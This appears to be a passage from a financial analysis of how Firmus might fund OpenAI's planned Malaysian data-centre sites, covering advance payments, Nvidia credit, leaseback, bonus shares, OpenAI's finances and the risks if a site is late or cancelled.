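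OpenAI could pay part of the rent in advance, as Microsoft did when it paid Nebius about 40% of a US$17.4 billion contract upfront. In the example, an advance of 13% of five years' rent would cover the US$870 million that lenders did not provide. If OpenAI paid the advance when Firmus ordered the servers, and OpenAI wanted a return of 8% a year, it would ask for a discount of about US$250 million, or 4% of the total rent. That discount is cheap for Firmus, but OpenAI is also short of cash, and paying early would remove some of the advantage of renting.

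Nvidia could instead let Firmus pay the rest of the server price six months after each delivery, which would save Firmus about US$110 million in interest. But OpenAI would have paid for only a few months when the full bill came due, so Firmus would still need a long-term loan. Nvidia might also ask for a higher price or a share of the revenue, as at Batam. A guarantee from Nvidia to lenders would help Firmus for longer, but it would make Firmus even more dependent on its main supplier.

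Firmus could also use sale and leaseback, which it promoted to investors in April. A property investor would buy the building and rent it back to Firmus, freeing the US$1.2 billion that Firmus spends on the building in the example. If the investor wanted 8% a year, the lease would cost Firmus US$96 million annually, about 7% of OpenAI's rent.

Such leases often last much longer than a contract for chips. Allens wrote that investors in data centres look for customer contracts of 10 to 15 years or more. If Firmus signed a 15-year lease and OpenAI left after five years, Firmus would still owe US$960 million in rent. If a landlord paid for the building from the start, Firmus would avoid the construction cost but would still risk owing rent after OpenAI left.

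The most realistic way for Firmus to pay for OpenAI's sites is probably to rent the buildings, borrow against the contract and take an advance payment from OpenAI. Firmus would then need less money from new shareholders than the listing plan implied. It would still need some share capital, because lenders want the owners to bear the first losses.

### Bonus shares after 30 November

Investors who buy into a private company shortly before a planned listing often ask for protection, such as the bonus shares Firmus had promised some of its backers, because they can't easily sell their shares if the listing fails.

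Bonus shares cost the company no cash, but they transfer part of its ownership from the other shareholders to the investors who receive them. For example, if investors holding a fifth of Firmus received one extra share for every ten they owned, the total number of shares would rise by 2%, and everyone else's stake would shrink by about the same proportion. The actual terms do not appear to be public, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

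The deadline passed without a listing, so Firmus probably owes these investors their shares. The exception would be if they agreed to give up or postpone that right, which they could have done as part of a new funding agreement. Any other investor would want to know the final number of shares before agreeing a price.

### The sites in December 2026

Neither Firmus nor OpenAI appears to have announced an address, a building permit or the start of construction for either Malaysian site by early December. A landlord may have applied for permits under its own name, so work could have begun without public mention of Firmus. There was no public sign that either company had changed or cancelled the contract.

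Firmus still has time to meet its September 2028 target. If a site takes 15 months from the start of construction to the first day of service, as in the example, work could begin as late as June 2027. Firmus would have to secure the financing, the grid connection and any US export licence well before then, or take over a building that someone else has already started.

Other projects need money sooner. The first part of the Batam project is due to open in the first quarter of 2027, according to Quartz, and prepayments for its chips are already falling due. In Tasmania, a council approved a Firmus facility in early November, while the planning minister was still considering a request to treat the Wesley Vale proposal as a major project, according to LAFM's *Firmus facility greenlit by council* (2026).

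If money remains short, Firmus has a strong reason to finish Batam before it starts on Malaysia. It has already committed to buy Batam's chips and would earn nothing from them without a working site. The Tech Capital reported that the US$25 billion to US$30 billion Firmus expects from Batam is based on existing customer commitments, which lenders could lend against. But OpenAI is a much better-known customer than the young companies at Batam, and losing its contract would damage Firmus's chances of raising money anywhere. Firmus might therefore open one Malaysian site first and delay the other.

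### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's revenue was US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it had an adjusted operating loss of US$10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Its annualised revenue was about US$50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

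If the Firmus contract is worth US$10 billion to US$30 billion over six years, the rent would average US$1.7 billion to US$5 billion a year. That is 3% to 10% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November, so OpenAI could afford this contract if it were the only one. Its plans as a whole are much harder to afford, because spending US$750 billion on compute over the five years to 2030 would average US$150 billion a year, three times that revenue. OpenAI will need either very fast growth or large amounts of outside money to meet all its commitments.

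Two months of flat revenue are too few to show that OpenAI's growth has ended. But they matter more to Firmus than to an established supplier, because OpenAI won't owe rent in Malaysia until the sites open, possibly in 2028, and Firmus's lenders have to judge what OpenAI's finances will look like then and for several years afterwards.

Lenders accept OpenAI's promise to pay as security, as they did for CoreWeave. But CoreWeave got its unusually low interest rate on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, which makes large profits. If lenders charged Firmus two percentage points more for an OpenAI contract than for a Meta contract, the extra interest on the example's loan would be about US$70 million a year, or 5% of the rent.

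Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus with as much as US$105 billion, which also suggests that OpenAI's credit alone was not enough for a project of that size. The Malaysian sites are far smaller, but similar backing from Nvidia would probably still reduce Firmus's interest costs more than another announcement from OpenAI would.

### If a site is late or cancelled

OpenAI's terms with Firmus are secret, but its agreement with CoreWeave and the financing of other neoclouds are a reasonable guide. The table assumes Firmus has already bought the machines for a 100 MW site.

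| Party | The site opens a few months late | OpenAI cancels before the site opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pays no rent, but has less capacity than it planned | Can reclaim the unearned part of any advance, but has to find other capacity |
| Firmus | Pays about US$29 million a month in interest and may owe compensation | Has to find another customer while still owing its lenders and landlord |
| Lenders | Wait for rent and may refuse to release more money | Can seize and sell the machines if Firmus defaults |
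| Nvidia | Keeps the money for delivered chips | Keeps that money, but may lose later orders and the value of its shares |
| Landlord | Collects rent from Firmus if the lease has begun | Depends on Firmus's remaining money or a new tenant |

If OpenAI cancelled before Firmus ordered the servers, the loss would be much smaller. In the example, Firmus has spent about US$500 million by the end of month 5, nearly all of it on a building that another company could use. By month 13 it owes US$4.28 billion. Lenders therefore have good reason to hold back most of the money until the building is nearly ready and Firmus has any export licence it needs.

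OpenAI would also lose money if it had paid a large advance. Firmus would probably have spent the advance on servers, and its lenders would have the first claim on them. OpenAI might have to wait behind the lenders for a refund, even if its contract entitled it to one. It could reduce this risk by paying in stages as Firmus finished parts of the site.

A refused export licence would let OpenAI cancel after thirty days if the Firmus contract has the same clause on government orders as CoreWeave's. If OpenAI cancelled, Firmus would lose the rent without being at fault. Firmus could try to send undelivered servers to Tasmania if it had a hall ready for them. Moving servers out of Malaysia after delivery would require a Malaysian permit and possibly a US licence.

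If OpenAI stopped paying after a site opened, Firmus would probably have the right to rent the machines to someone else and claim the difference from OpenAI. American AI companies would be the easiest replacements, because the November rule restricts large-scale renting by Chinese companies. While compute remains scarce, Firmus could probably find one. In a downturn, it would compete for customers with every other neocloud that OpenAI had stopped paying.
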